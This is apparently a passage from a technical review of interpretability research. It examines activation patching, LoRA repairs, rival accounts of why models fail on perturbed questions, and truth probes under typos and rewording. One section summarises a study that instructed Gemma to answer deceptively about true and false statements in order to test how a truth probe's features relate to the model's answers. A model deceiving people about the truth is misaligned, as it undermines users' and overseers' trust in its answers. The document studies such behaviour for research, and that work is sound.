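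Patching may also work better in early layers for a reason unrelated to where the fault lies. As the model writes its solution, each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. Patching the prompt at layer 5 corrects the information new tokens get from it in later layers, but patching at layer 25 leaves them with perturbed information in most of the layers before it. If sensitivity also grows with depth, as it does in Llama, the patching and sensitivity maps will run in opposite directions even if no layer is especially at fault. Phi's result is harder to explain this way because its sensitivity is high in the early layers. The explanation would fit if that spike lasts only a few layers and the distance then gradually rises again.

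The causality map also depends on which tokens the experimenter restores. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small ten-layer model on number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers and restored the clean states one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from restoring the final position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

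Experimenters tend to find that early layers matter when they restore only the misspelt word, and that late layers matter when they restore only the last token. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a trained prefix changed a Gemma model's judgements about syllogisms. Across 24 cases, restoring every token of the original prompt at one layer recovered 79% of the change in score. Restoring only the answer token recovered 1%, and restoring only the syllogism recovered about 0%.

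### Where a trained correction helps

For the repair map, Labiosa and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a small correction to a weight matrix $W$ while leaving the original weights fixed:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 4$, as in this study, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 33,000 trained values instead of 16.8 million. The researchers placed these adapters in the attention blocks of about five neighbouring layers at a time and trained them on perturbed problems with clean solutions as targets. The table gives the change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

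| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most of the adapters made the models worse, and the best gain was 1.1 points. The study excludes Mistral from these comparisons because the learning rate seems to have been too high for it, and Gemma because the adapters had almost no effect on it.

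Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to "cascade disruption", in which an adapter changes how the model processes every input, including clean ones, and every later layer receives the altered states. When they compared adapted and original models on clean problems, the states were identical before the adapted layers and differed in every layer after them. The total difference was largest for adapters in the earliest layers, and adapters that caused more disruption tended to give lower accuracy.

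This may explain why the deepest adapters did the least harm, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table well. The total disruption is a sum over later layers, so early adapters have more layers over which to accumulate it. The worst layers for an adapter were in the middle, whereas layers 0 to 4 should have been the worst if total disruption determined the damage. On Phi, the layers where patching worked best, 1 to 8, were among the less harmful places for an adapter. On Llama, adapters that the researchers trained in layers 10 to 14 in a later repetition lost 12.2 points. The researchers' claim that patching identifies the most damaging places is therefore too strong, although it clearly didn't identify good ones.

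The losses may also have little to do with typos. Adapters in all layers reduced accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, about as much as on perturbed ones. The training may just have made the models worse at maths, perhaps by teaching them a different style of solution. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the adapters had almost no effect on Phi or Qwen, except for a 1.8-point loss in Phi with adapters in layers 10 to 14. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that damage builds up over a long written solution, which multiple-choice questions don't require. Training on corrupted text can also help. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned the same Llama model on corrupted questions with short answers, it generally became more robust.

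Other researchers have found that the layers where patching has a large effect aren't necessarily good layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used the ROME method to overwrite 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by changing the weights of one MLP block. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. *Behemoth* (2026), which uses synthetic facts, reports that patching identified good layers for ROME but not for fine-tuning.

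In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models that name a former office-holder unless the prompt includes a date. Patching, which copied the last token's state from the dated prompt into the undated one, worked best in late layers. But adding a fixed correction vector in an early layer worked at least as well as adding it where patching worked best, and better on Mistral (45% of cases against 32%). This mismatch is the reverse of the one Labiosa found, so Labiosa's advice to place repairs in the deepest layers may apply only to the kind of adapter and task Labiosa studied.

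These mismatches aren't surprising, because a patch and a repair do different jobs. A patch copies in the right state for one problem, which requires having the clean version of that problem. A repair, such as an adapter or fixed vector, has to work on problems it hasn't seen without disturbing the ones the model already solves.

### A gain that came from cut-off answers

In an earlier version of Labiosa and colleagues' experiments, a limit on answer length made adapters appear to improve accuracy when they actually reduced it. The test stopped each answer after 100 tokens, often before the model had finished its solution, and scored unfinished answers as empty. Under this limit, adapters in layers 15 to 19 of Phi, trained with an extra term that discouraged large changes to the model's states, raised accuracy by 7.3 points. When the researchers increased the limit to 512 tokens, the same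 adapters reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. A set of adapters for Qwen went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

A short limit on answer length favours any change that makes answers shorter. Suppose a model would solve 80% of problems if it could finish, but the limit cuts off half of its answers, so it scores 40%. An adapted model that would solve only 70% but has a fifth of its answers cut off scores 56%. The adapter seems to raise accuracy by 16 points, but without the limit it would lower accuracy by 10. Labiosa and colleagues recommend comparing each intervention with a control that produces answers of the same length. Perturbations can create the same problem, because a rewording may lead to a longer solution that gets cut off, which may look like a failure of reasoning.

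### Three failure types, each based on one model

Han and colleagues also used patching to explain failures on GSM8K, but proposed that models fail in three distinct ways. They used 677 pairs of problems, in which the variant changed either the characters' names (341 pairs) or the format of the numbers (336 pairs). A "flip" is a pair in which the model solves the original but fails the variant.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
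|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, changed names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, reformatted numbers | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips recovered by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips repaired by steering | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| Flips repaired by fine-tuning a few layers | 4.9% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| Proposed failure type | distributed | localized | entangled |

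The flip rates are shares of all pairs, even though a problem can flip only if the model solved the original. Mistral's 45.1% is 305 flips out of 677 pairs. If Mistral had solved 450 originals, for example, it would have lost 68% of its correct answers. Dividing by all pairs makes a weak model look more stable, because problems it never solved count as not having flipped.

The rates for reformatted numbers are surprisingly high. In Labiosa's study, Llama solved 78.4% of clean problems. If it did about as well here, changes such as "$5" to "5 dollars" ruined more than half of its correct answers, whereas Labiosa's typing errors ruined only 10% to 13%. Mistral's rate of 63.1% is higher than the 59.6% of clean problems that a newer version of the model solved in Labiosa's study. The two studies used different prompts and problems, but scoring might also have raised the rates, for instance if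 the scorer rejected "18 dollars" when it expected "18". Han and colleagues don't report a length limit for answers, so cut-off solutions could be another cause.

To trace the flips through the layers, they applied the logit lens to both versions of each problem. At each layer $l$ they computed $\Delta_l$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of token probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layer-to-layer steps in which this divergence grows:

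$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L - l_0} \sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_{l+1} > \Delta_l]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $l_0$ is the first layer at which the two versions have different top tokens, and the bracket is 1 if the divergence grew and 0 otherwise. If the divergence goes from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, it grows in three of four steps and the index is 0.75. The index ignores the size of each step, so it would still be 0.75 if the last value were 0.11.

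The index was higher for flips than for other pairs on all three models, but the differences were small. On Mistral it averaged 0.616 for flips and 0.545 for other pairs, and on Qwen 0.500 and 0.472. Its AUC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. On Qwen, the layer at which the top tokens first differed predicted flips better, with an AUC of 0.605.

Han and colleagues classify each model's failures into one of three types, mainly by patching. For 60 flips per model, they restored the original states at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. They call the failures localized if patching recovers more than 50% of them. If it recovers less than 10%, they remove the output of one attention or MLP block at a time. They call the failures distributed if removing attention blocks corrects more answers, and entangled if removing MLP blocks does.

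The evidence for each type of failure comes from a single model, so the types can't be separated from other peculiarities of Mistral, Llama or Qwen. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is especially weak. Removing attention corrected 27 Mistral failures and removing MLP blocks corrected 21, while for Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29. Differences of five or six cases out of 60 could easily be due to chance.

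Han and colleagues argue that the repair rates support their classification, because Llama's localized failures were the easiest to repair. Steering fixed 27 of 222 Llama flips (12%), 14 of 195 Qwen flips (7%) and 16 of 305 Mistral flips (5%). The difference between Llama and Mistral is larger than chance would readily explain, but the difference between Llama and Qwen is less than two standard errors. With only three models, Llama would also come first one time in three if the failure types were unrelated to repair. Even on Llama, where patching recovered 72% of failures, the best repair fixed only 12%.

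These repair rates also aren't comparable with Labiosa's. Han's team fine-tuned layers 3 to 5 of Llama and fixed 25 flips, while Labiosa's adapters in layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 of the same model reduced its accuracy. Both results could be right, because Han's figure counts only repaired failures, while Labiosa's also counts correct answers that the adapters made wrong.

### Zero recoveries out of 60

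Han and colleagues interpret the failure of patching on Qwen2.5-7B as a sign that the disturbance had spread through many layers and components. But they report no test in which every layer is restored, so their low recovery rates may instead reflect the patching procedure. Labiosa and colleagues ran that test on their own procedure, and it recovered only 67% of failures on Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral also failed the check, while Llama passed with 90%. Qwen and Mistral are also the two models on which Han's patching hardly worked.

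The 67% ceiling can't fully explain a recovery rate of exactly zero, which is strange even if the failures are widely spread. Restoring the changed tokens just after the first layer should almost recreate the original prompt, because the change has had little chance to affect other tokens. A correctly aligned patch there should therefore recover many answers, whatever happens in later layers.

Misaligned tokens are one possible cause. Han's formula copies the state at position $t$ in the original to position $t$ in the variant. If a reformatted number adds a token, the later positions hold different words, and the patch creates a mixture of states that no real text would produce. Timing is another possible cause, because if the model has already written a wrong calculation, restoring the question may come too late to change the result. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses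 on the answer token and may miss effects on earlier reasoning.

Other results also make it doubtful that Qwen's failures are inherently hard to patch. Removing a single MLP block, a change at one layer, corrected 29 of Han's 60 Qwen failures. Labiosa and colleagues recovered up to 82% of failures on the larger Qwen2.5-14B by restoring one layer, although a random patch recovered 20.5%. Hossain and colleagues changed 85% of outdated answers on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a patch to a single token at one layer. Their task needed only a short answer, so the result doesn't show that patching would work on long maths solutions.

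### An experiment that would settle it

The two explanations make different predictions about Qwen2.5-7B, and an experimenter could test them as follows:

1. Collect new flips with a generous length limit, and read the wrong answers to exclude formatting errors.
2. Keep only pairs in which both versions have the same number of tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026) did this for prompts about drugs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead matched corresponding parts of prompts with different lengths.
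3. Restore every layer and every prompt token before the model starts writing. This should recover nearly all the answers, and if it doesn't, the procedure needs fixing before the experiment continues.
4. Restore the update that each layer adds to the residual stream, first for single layers and then for blocks of two, four and eight consecutive layers.
5. Repeat step 4 with updates of the same size taken from unrelated problems.

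Step 4 uses each layer's update because the residual stream is a running total. Restoring the total at one layer also undoes the damage from earlier layers, so it doesn't show where the damage occurred. Testing blocks of layers matters because a failed single-layer patch could mean either that the mechanism is distributed or that it is local and the patch missed it, as Marín (2026) points out in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*.

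If restoring one layer's update recovers most answers, Qwen's failures are localized and the earlier result of zero was an artefact. If restoring any single layer recovers few answers but recovery rises steadily as the restored blocks get wider, the failures are distributed. To test whether these failure types are useful, the experimenter would then need to classify individual failures rather than whole models, and check in several models whether the localized failures are easier to repair than the others.

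## Rival accounts of representational failure and what each predicts

A model can get a reworded question wrong for several internal reasons, which call for different repairs. More training data might help if the model never learned to tell true statements from false ones, but it would be an indirect fix if the model's internal states distinguish them and later layers overwrite the result.

### Seven accounts of a wrong answer

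Each account concerns some matter on which the answer depends, such as whether a statement is true.

- Missing information means that the model never encoded the matter, even in the clean run. If it answered the original question correctly, it did so by luck or from another cue, such as a memorised phrase.
- Collapse means that the clean states distinguished the cases but the perturbed states don't, so no probe could tell them apart.
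- Displacement means that the perturbed states still distinguish the cases, but along a different direction, which the later layers don't use.
- Fragmentation means that the model learned several separate encodings of one notion, each tied to a context such as a wording or a language. The perturbation switches it to an encoding that serves the task less well.
- Readout failure means that the state still carries the information in its usual form, but the model doesn't compute the answer from it.
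- Override means that the state carries the information in its usual form, but a later component adds something that outweighs it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, proposes this explanation for miscounted words.
- A measurement artefact is an apparent internal failure produced by the probe, the patching procedure or the scoring. It competes with all the other accounts, because a faulty test can imitate any of them.

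In both displacement and readout failure, the information survives but doesn't reach the answer. Displacement changes the internal state, while readout failure changes how later layers use it.

### Four failures in a two-number model

Suppose a model's internal state consists of only two numbers. In clean runs it is (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. The model answers "true" if the first number is above zero and "false" otherwise. A rewording could then cause any of four failures:

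1. Collapse sends both states to (0, 0).
2. Displacement sends them to (0, 1) and (0, −1).
3. Readout failure leaves the states in place, but the answer now depends on the second number, which is zero for both.
4. Override leaves the states in place until a late component adds (−3, 0), which turns them into (−2, 0) and (−4, 0).

In all four cases, the model answers "false" to every statement, so it gets the true ones wrong and the false ones right. Only internal tests can tell the four failures apart.

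A transferred probe keeps the rule it learned from clean states, which is to classify a statement as true if the first number is above zero. After collapse or displacement, the first number is always zero, so the probe's accuracy is 50%. Under readout failure and override, its accuracy is 100% if the experimenter records the state before the late component acts. If the experimenter records it afterwards, accuracy under override drops to 50%. The AUC is still 1 because override shifts every state by the same amount, which leaves true statements (−2) higher than false ones (−4).

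A retrained probe can learn a new rule, so it scores 100% in three of the four cases. After displacement, for example, it learns to use the second number. It still scores 50% after collapse, because no rule can separate identical states.

A clean-state patch, again applied before the late component, resets the first number to 1 or −1. This restores the answers after collapse or displacement. Under readout failure, the patch replaces (1, 0) with (1, 0), so nothing changes. Under override, the late component still subtracts 3, so the answer is still "false".

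Removing the late component restores the answers only under override. The other failures don't depend on it.

| Account | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Clean-state patch | Removal of the late component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 50% | 50% | no effect | no effect |
| Collapse | 50% | 50% | restores answers | no effect |
| Displacement | 50% | 100% | restores answers | no effect |
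| Fragmentation | 50% | 100% | restores answers | no effect |
| Readout failure | 100% | 100% | no effect | no effect |
| Override | 100% | 100% | no effect | restores answers |

In the table's missing-information case, both kinds of statement are assumed to have the state (0, 0) even in the clean run, so the patch has nothing useful to copy. In the fragmentation case, the model is assumed to have learned to encode truth in the first number for one wording and in the second for another, while the answer depends only on the first number.

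The patch results hold only if the patch restores one state and leaves the rest of the perturbed run alone. Rewording a prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so if the later layers behave differently, the cause must be something else in the run, such as the states at other tokens. The identity patch would restore the clean answer under every account, so it can't help distinguish between them.

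### What these tests can't separate

Some pairs of accounts differ in only one column of the table. Only the retrained probe separates collapse from displacement, only the removal test separates readout failure from override, and only the patch separates missing information from collapse, though training a probe on the clean states would also separate that last pair. Together, these three tests distinguish every account in the table except displacement and fragmentation. In this idealised case, adding the transferred probe doesn't separate any more accounts. On its own, it can't establish that information was lost, because it also fails after displacement.

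None of the four tests can separate displacement from fragmentation, because both accounts predict the same perturbed states. They differ over what the model learned before the perturbation. Rozner and Shain's method of training on one altered example could test this difference, because a fact taught in one wording should spread much less to the other wording if the model keeps separate encodings.

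A probe trained on both wordings together can succeed even if the wordings don't share a single encoding. In the two-number model, the two numbers add up to 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, before and after displacement, so the joint probe scores 100% even though the model uses only the first number. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on many kinds of statement worked where probes trained on one kind had failed to transfer. They suggest that the general direction might be a combination of more specific ones.

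Measurement artefacts can produce the results in any row of the table. A probe retrained on too few examples may fail on displaced states, which looks like collapse. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons, which could make collapse look like readout failure. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists three such reasons: the probe's own capacity, biases built into the model's architecture, and information that was already in the input. A patch that puts clean states at the wrong tokens has little effect, which also looks like readout failure.

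The removal test can lead to a different mistake. Suppose the states have collapsed, and the experimenter makes an unrelated edit that happens to add 3 to the first number, so the model now answers "true" to everything. If the experimenter tests only the failures, which are all true statements, the edit seems to repair 100% of them. Testing the false statements too would show that the edit made the model get every one of them wrong.

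### The evidence for fragmentation

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage. Fragmentation corresponds to fracture, not entanglement. If the hypothesis is right, a model could do well on a benchmark and still fail on rewordings that were rare in its training data.

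Kumar's team looked inside only small networks that generate images. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so it encodes a single picture, and the researchers can display each neuron's output across that whole picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained networks with the same layout to reproduce those pictures, using gradient descent, the standard training method.

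In their main example, the two networks produced identical-looking pictures of a skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry emerged in the early layers, and changing certain single weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Two networks can therefore behave identically and have very different internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations may agree on all the observed data and still disagree under intervention. But training a network on a single skull does little to make it learn that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model encounters addition in a huge number of contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation.

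Their direct evidence from language models consists of twelve answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list, but failed all three times to replace every other word in a sentence.

Kumar and colleagues overstate the GPT-3 result when they call it clear evidence of fracture, because quite different internal failures can produce identical outputs, as the two-number model shows. GPT-3 might have used one adding mechanism for both questions and had a smaller margin on the one about animals. The GPT-4o comparison has another problem, because its two tasks aren't equivalent. The sentence began "I am", and each time the model replaced "I" with "You" or "We" it also changed "am" to fit, whereas a list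 of numbers has no grammar to preserve.

The hypothesis also draws on other researchers' studies of transformers. One network trained on Othello moves seems to have learned many local rules instead of the game's general rules. Language models seem to do arithmetic with many heuristics, each of which applies only to some numbers.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, provide more direct evidence by deliberately creating the conditions for fragmentation. They made several copies of the vocabulary, then trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on web text. The word "apple" might be token 500 in the first copy and token 16,500 in the second. Each copy carried the same kind of text, so a model could in principle learn English once and use it for all of them.

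The models mostly failed to share what they learned between copies. With eight copies, a 42-million-parameter model needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a given prediction error as it did with one. A shared solution did exist, because the extra steps were no longer needed when training started with the same vector for a word such as "apple" in every copy. Showing the models the same text in two copies side by side was much less effective. They quickly learned to translate between the copies, but with only two copies this didn't help them share what they had learned. With eight copies it did help, though at 1 billion parameters half of the data had to be translation pairs.

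Separate vocabularies are a worst case, as Howe and Wingate acknowledge. A paraphrase usually shares many words with the original, and even different languages share names and digits. When Howe and Wingate trained small models on several natural languages, they found partial sharing. The results show that training can leave a model with redundant encodings when better solutions are available, but not that this is why larger models fail on reworded questions.

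The best evidence against fragmentation comes from arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. In the second half of the largest model's layers, they identified the MLP neurons that most affected the answer in each format. The three sets overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged the models' arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

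Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Using random neurons instead corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that the failures occur because this mechanism is in the wrong state.

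The repair rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the copied activity may have contained the finished answer. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers copied activity from layer 16 upwards, and a probe could read the answer from layer 19 onwards. Many of the shared neurons also respond to properties of the result, such as its digits, and not to the numbers in the question. A donor run with different numbers can help test this, because if copying its activity makes the model output the donor's result, the neurons are passing on an answer. The design includes such donors, but the high repair rates come from donors that solved the same calculation.

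The study also does not show whether the model processes the three formats through separate pathways before they reach the shared neurons. Arithmetic could still be fragmented by number range, since a neuron that responds only to results between 100 and 200 could be useful in all three formats. A claim of fragmentation therefore has to specify both the concept and the contexts that supposedly divide it.

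### From a test result to an explanation

To get from the result of a stress test to one of these accounts, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The perturbed input asks the same thing as the original.
2. The measurement reads a state that the model uses.
3. The favoured account predicts the result.
4. The rival accounts don't.

If all four hold, the result supports the favoured account. Each premise can fail independently of the others.

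A change in meaning can produce exactly the same results as an internal failure, which threatens the first premise. Suppose half of the rewordings accidentally reverse the truth of a statement, and the two-number model processes all of them correctly. The experimenter, who still scores against the original answers, finds (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often among the supposedly true statements. Both probes score 50%, and copying in the clean states restores the expected answers. These results match the row for collapse, although nothing has gone wrong inside the model.

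The experimenter can ask several people to answer the variants, then use their answers instead of the original ones to score the model and train the probes. If the apparent collapse persists on the items where people agree, a change of meaning is much less likely to explain it.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The second premise fails if a probe reads information that plays no part in the answer. In the two-number model, suppose the second number is a copy of the first, so that the clean states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the answer still depends only on the first number. If a rewording sets that number to zero, the states become (0, 1) and (0, −1), just as they do in displacement. Here, however, the encoding that the model used has collapsed rather than moved, leaving only the copy that it never used.

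A probe fitted to the first number would then give the same results as displacement. A probe fitted to the second would score 100% throughout, as in readout failure. The experimenter can check for a second encoding by removing the first number from the clean states and training another probe on what is left. If that probe still works, the second encoding existed before the perturbation.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far an existing linear probe for truth overlaps with what a model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively about whether factual statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's states at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's preference for "True"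 over "False".

Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means that most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive. The researchers then removed different groups of features and counted how often the answer changed:

- Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%.
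- Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%.
- Removing random features changed 1%.

The features that ranked highly only for the probe produced a relative shift of 0.24 in the probe's output, compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

The researchers selected the shared features for their influence on the answer, which explains part of the gap between shared and probe-only features. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The more useful finding is that the probe's most heavily weighted features had little effect.

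It is less clear whether the shared features carry information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues argue that removing the features takes away evidence for "True". But the same pattern would appear if the features favoured the answer "True" regardless of the statement.

A stricter definition of encoding can exclude some misleading probes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, sets three conditions. A linear probe must recover the right answer from the model's internal state. It must give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Sham and random probe directions must perform no better than chance on both tasks. The second condition matters most in a stress test, because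 a probe that relied on the wording would probably fail it.

The study then subtracts the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers from the probe's accuracy. A large gap shows that the states contain information missing from the answers, but readout failure, override and an unused spare copy could each cause it. A probe can also pick up information that the model uses for some other purpose. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a probe can predict a later story event from a model's state, the state may reflect anticipation of that event or merely information that helps with the current prediction.

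The best defence of the second premise is therefore to intervene on the direction that the probe reads. If moving the state along that direction changes the answer, and equally large moves in other directions don't, the model uses something that lies along it. The problem of artificial states remains, and an edit may also affect other information. Still, this intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe score, and it can be combined with patching from real runs.

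### Predictions made after the fact

An experimenter who can choose the layer, probe and threshold after seeing the results can make almost any account fit. If a transferred probe fails at layer 10 but works at layer 20, one researcher might report displacement at layer 10, while another might cite layer 20 as evidence that the representation survived.

Kumar's hypothesis has a similar weakness, because behavioural evidence alone cannot refute it. Inconsistent answers count as signs of fracture, but consistent answers may just mean that training covered more cases and left the fracture in place. Kumar and colleagues are right that good performance doesn't prove that a model's representations are unified, but refuting their hypothesis would take internal evidence, such as the shared neurons that Naganna reports.

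*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the general question of whether models encode features as directions isn't well defined. A testable claim has to name one feature and specify whether it is about how the representation forms or how the model uses it. Most of the accounts here can meet this standard. For example, "after typos, a retrained probe at layer 15 will recover truth but a transferred one won't" is a claim about formation, and "patching in the clean state at that layer will restore the answer" is a claim about use.

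The remedy is to make these choices before running the decisive test, or at least on separate data. *Causal Tongue-Tie* chose its layer using only commonsense questions and kept the questions that contradict common sense for the test. An account proposed after looking at the data may still be correct, but it needs to predict a new result.

### When causes combine

Even a prediction made in advance is weak evidence if the rival accounts make the same one. For two accounts $A$ and $B$ and a result $r$,

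$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)}$$

Suppose a transferred probe would fail 90% of the time after either collapse or displacement, so its failure leaves the odds between them unchanged. If a retrained probe would fail 90% of the time after collapse but only 10% of the time after displacement, its failure multiplies the odds in favour of collapse by nine. With too few training examples, the retrained probe might fail 45% of the time after displacement, and its failure would only double the odds. Training a fresh probe on an equally small set of clean states shows how much the shortage of examples contributes to failure.

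A real failure may also have more than one cause, whereas the fourth premise presents the accounts as alternatives. Suppose a rewording shrinks the two-number states to (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), and a late component then adds (−0.5, 0). The first numbers end up at −0.3 and −0.7, so the model again answers "false" to everything. Neither change alone would cause this, because the true statement's first number would be 0.2 without the late component and 0.5 without the shrinkage. The clean-state patch and the removal of the component therefore each restore the answers, a combination that matches no row of the table.

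A stronger mixture is more misleading because its results match those for missing information, even though the clean states encoded truth perfectly. If the states collapse completely and the late component also adds (−3, 0), both probes score 50% before the component acts. The patch alone has no effect because the component still pushes the answer to "false", and removing the component alone leaves the states at (0, 0).

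The experimenter can separate the causes in such cases by applying the two interventions individually and then together. In the second mixture, only the combination restores the answers, whereas with missing information even the combination fails. In the first mixture, the experimenter can use the margin to measure how much each cause contributes. For a true statement, the margin is −0.3 in the perturbed run, 0.5 after the patch, 0.2 after removing the component and 1 after both. The patch therefore adds 0.8 and the removal adds 0.5, which together account for the whole fall of 1.3. In a real model, the effects may not add up this way, because later layers aren't linear. The experimenter would then have to report each intervention's effect with and without the other, and might find that no single account explains most of the failures.

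## Whether a model's representation of truth survives typos and rewording

A language model's internal states usually distinguish true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. A linear probe trained on labelled statements finds a truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones. Such probes often fail when the statements are misspelled or reworded, and researchers disagree about why. The model may no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, it may distinguish them along a different direction, it may have encoded truth in several separate ways from the start, or the probe may be flawed.

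### Training the probe on altered statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that a model's representation of truth collapses under typos and rewording. They studied ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They used four datasets: True-False (simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals), MMLU, OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For the last three, they paired each question with one of its possible answers and labelled the pair true if the answer was right.

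They measured how well a model separates true from false in three ways. Two were probes that read the state at the statement's last token, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), asks the model itself whether the statement is correct, after six worked examples, and compares the probabilities of the two answer letters. The researchers then altered the statements in five ways:

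- They made one to five random character edits.
- They inserted stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- They negated the statements and reversed the labels to match.
- They rearranged the clauses into "Yoda speak", as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the statements into French and Spanish by machine.

The researchers put these changes on one scale by measuring how unfamiliar each text was to a model. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check the measure against it. Across 12 versions of True-False, those with higher perplexity tended to have fewer matching six-token sequences in the data (correlation −0.69).

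Finally, they fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. A negative slope means truth becomes harder to detect as the text becomes less familiar. For Llama 3.1 8B and the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.43 on True-False, −0.46 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Across all models, datasets and methods, the slopes ranged from +0.45 to −5.30, and 106 of 120 were negative. Thirteen of the 14 exceptions came from Gemma models. The table gives the slopes for five models on True-False.

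| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The signs of these slopes are more informative than their sizes. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but the slope between two fully standardized variables equals their correlation, which can't be below −1. A slope of −1.76 must therefore be on some other scale, and it is unclear how large a change in AUC it represents.

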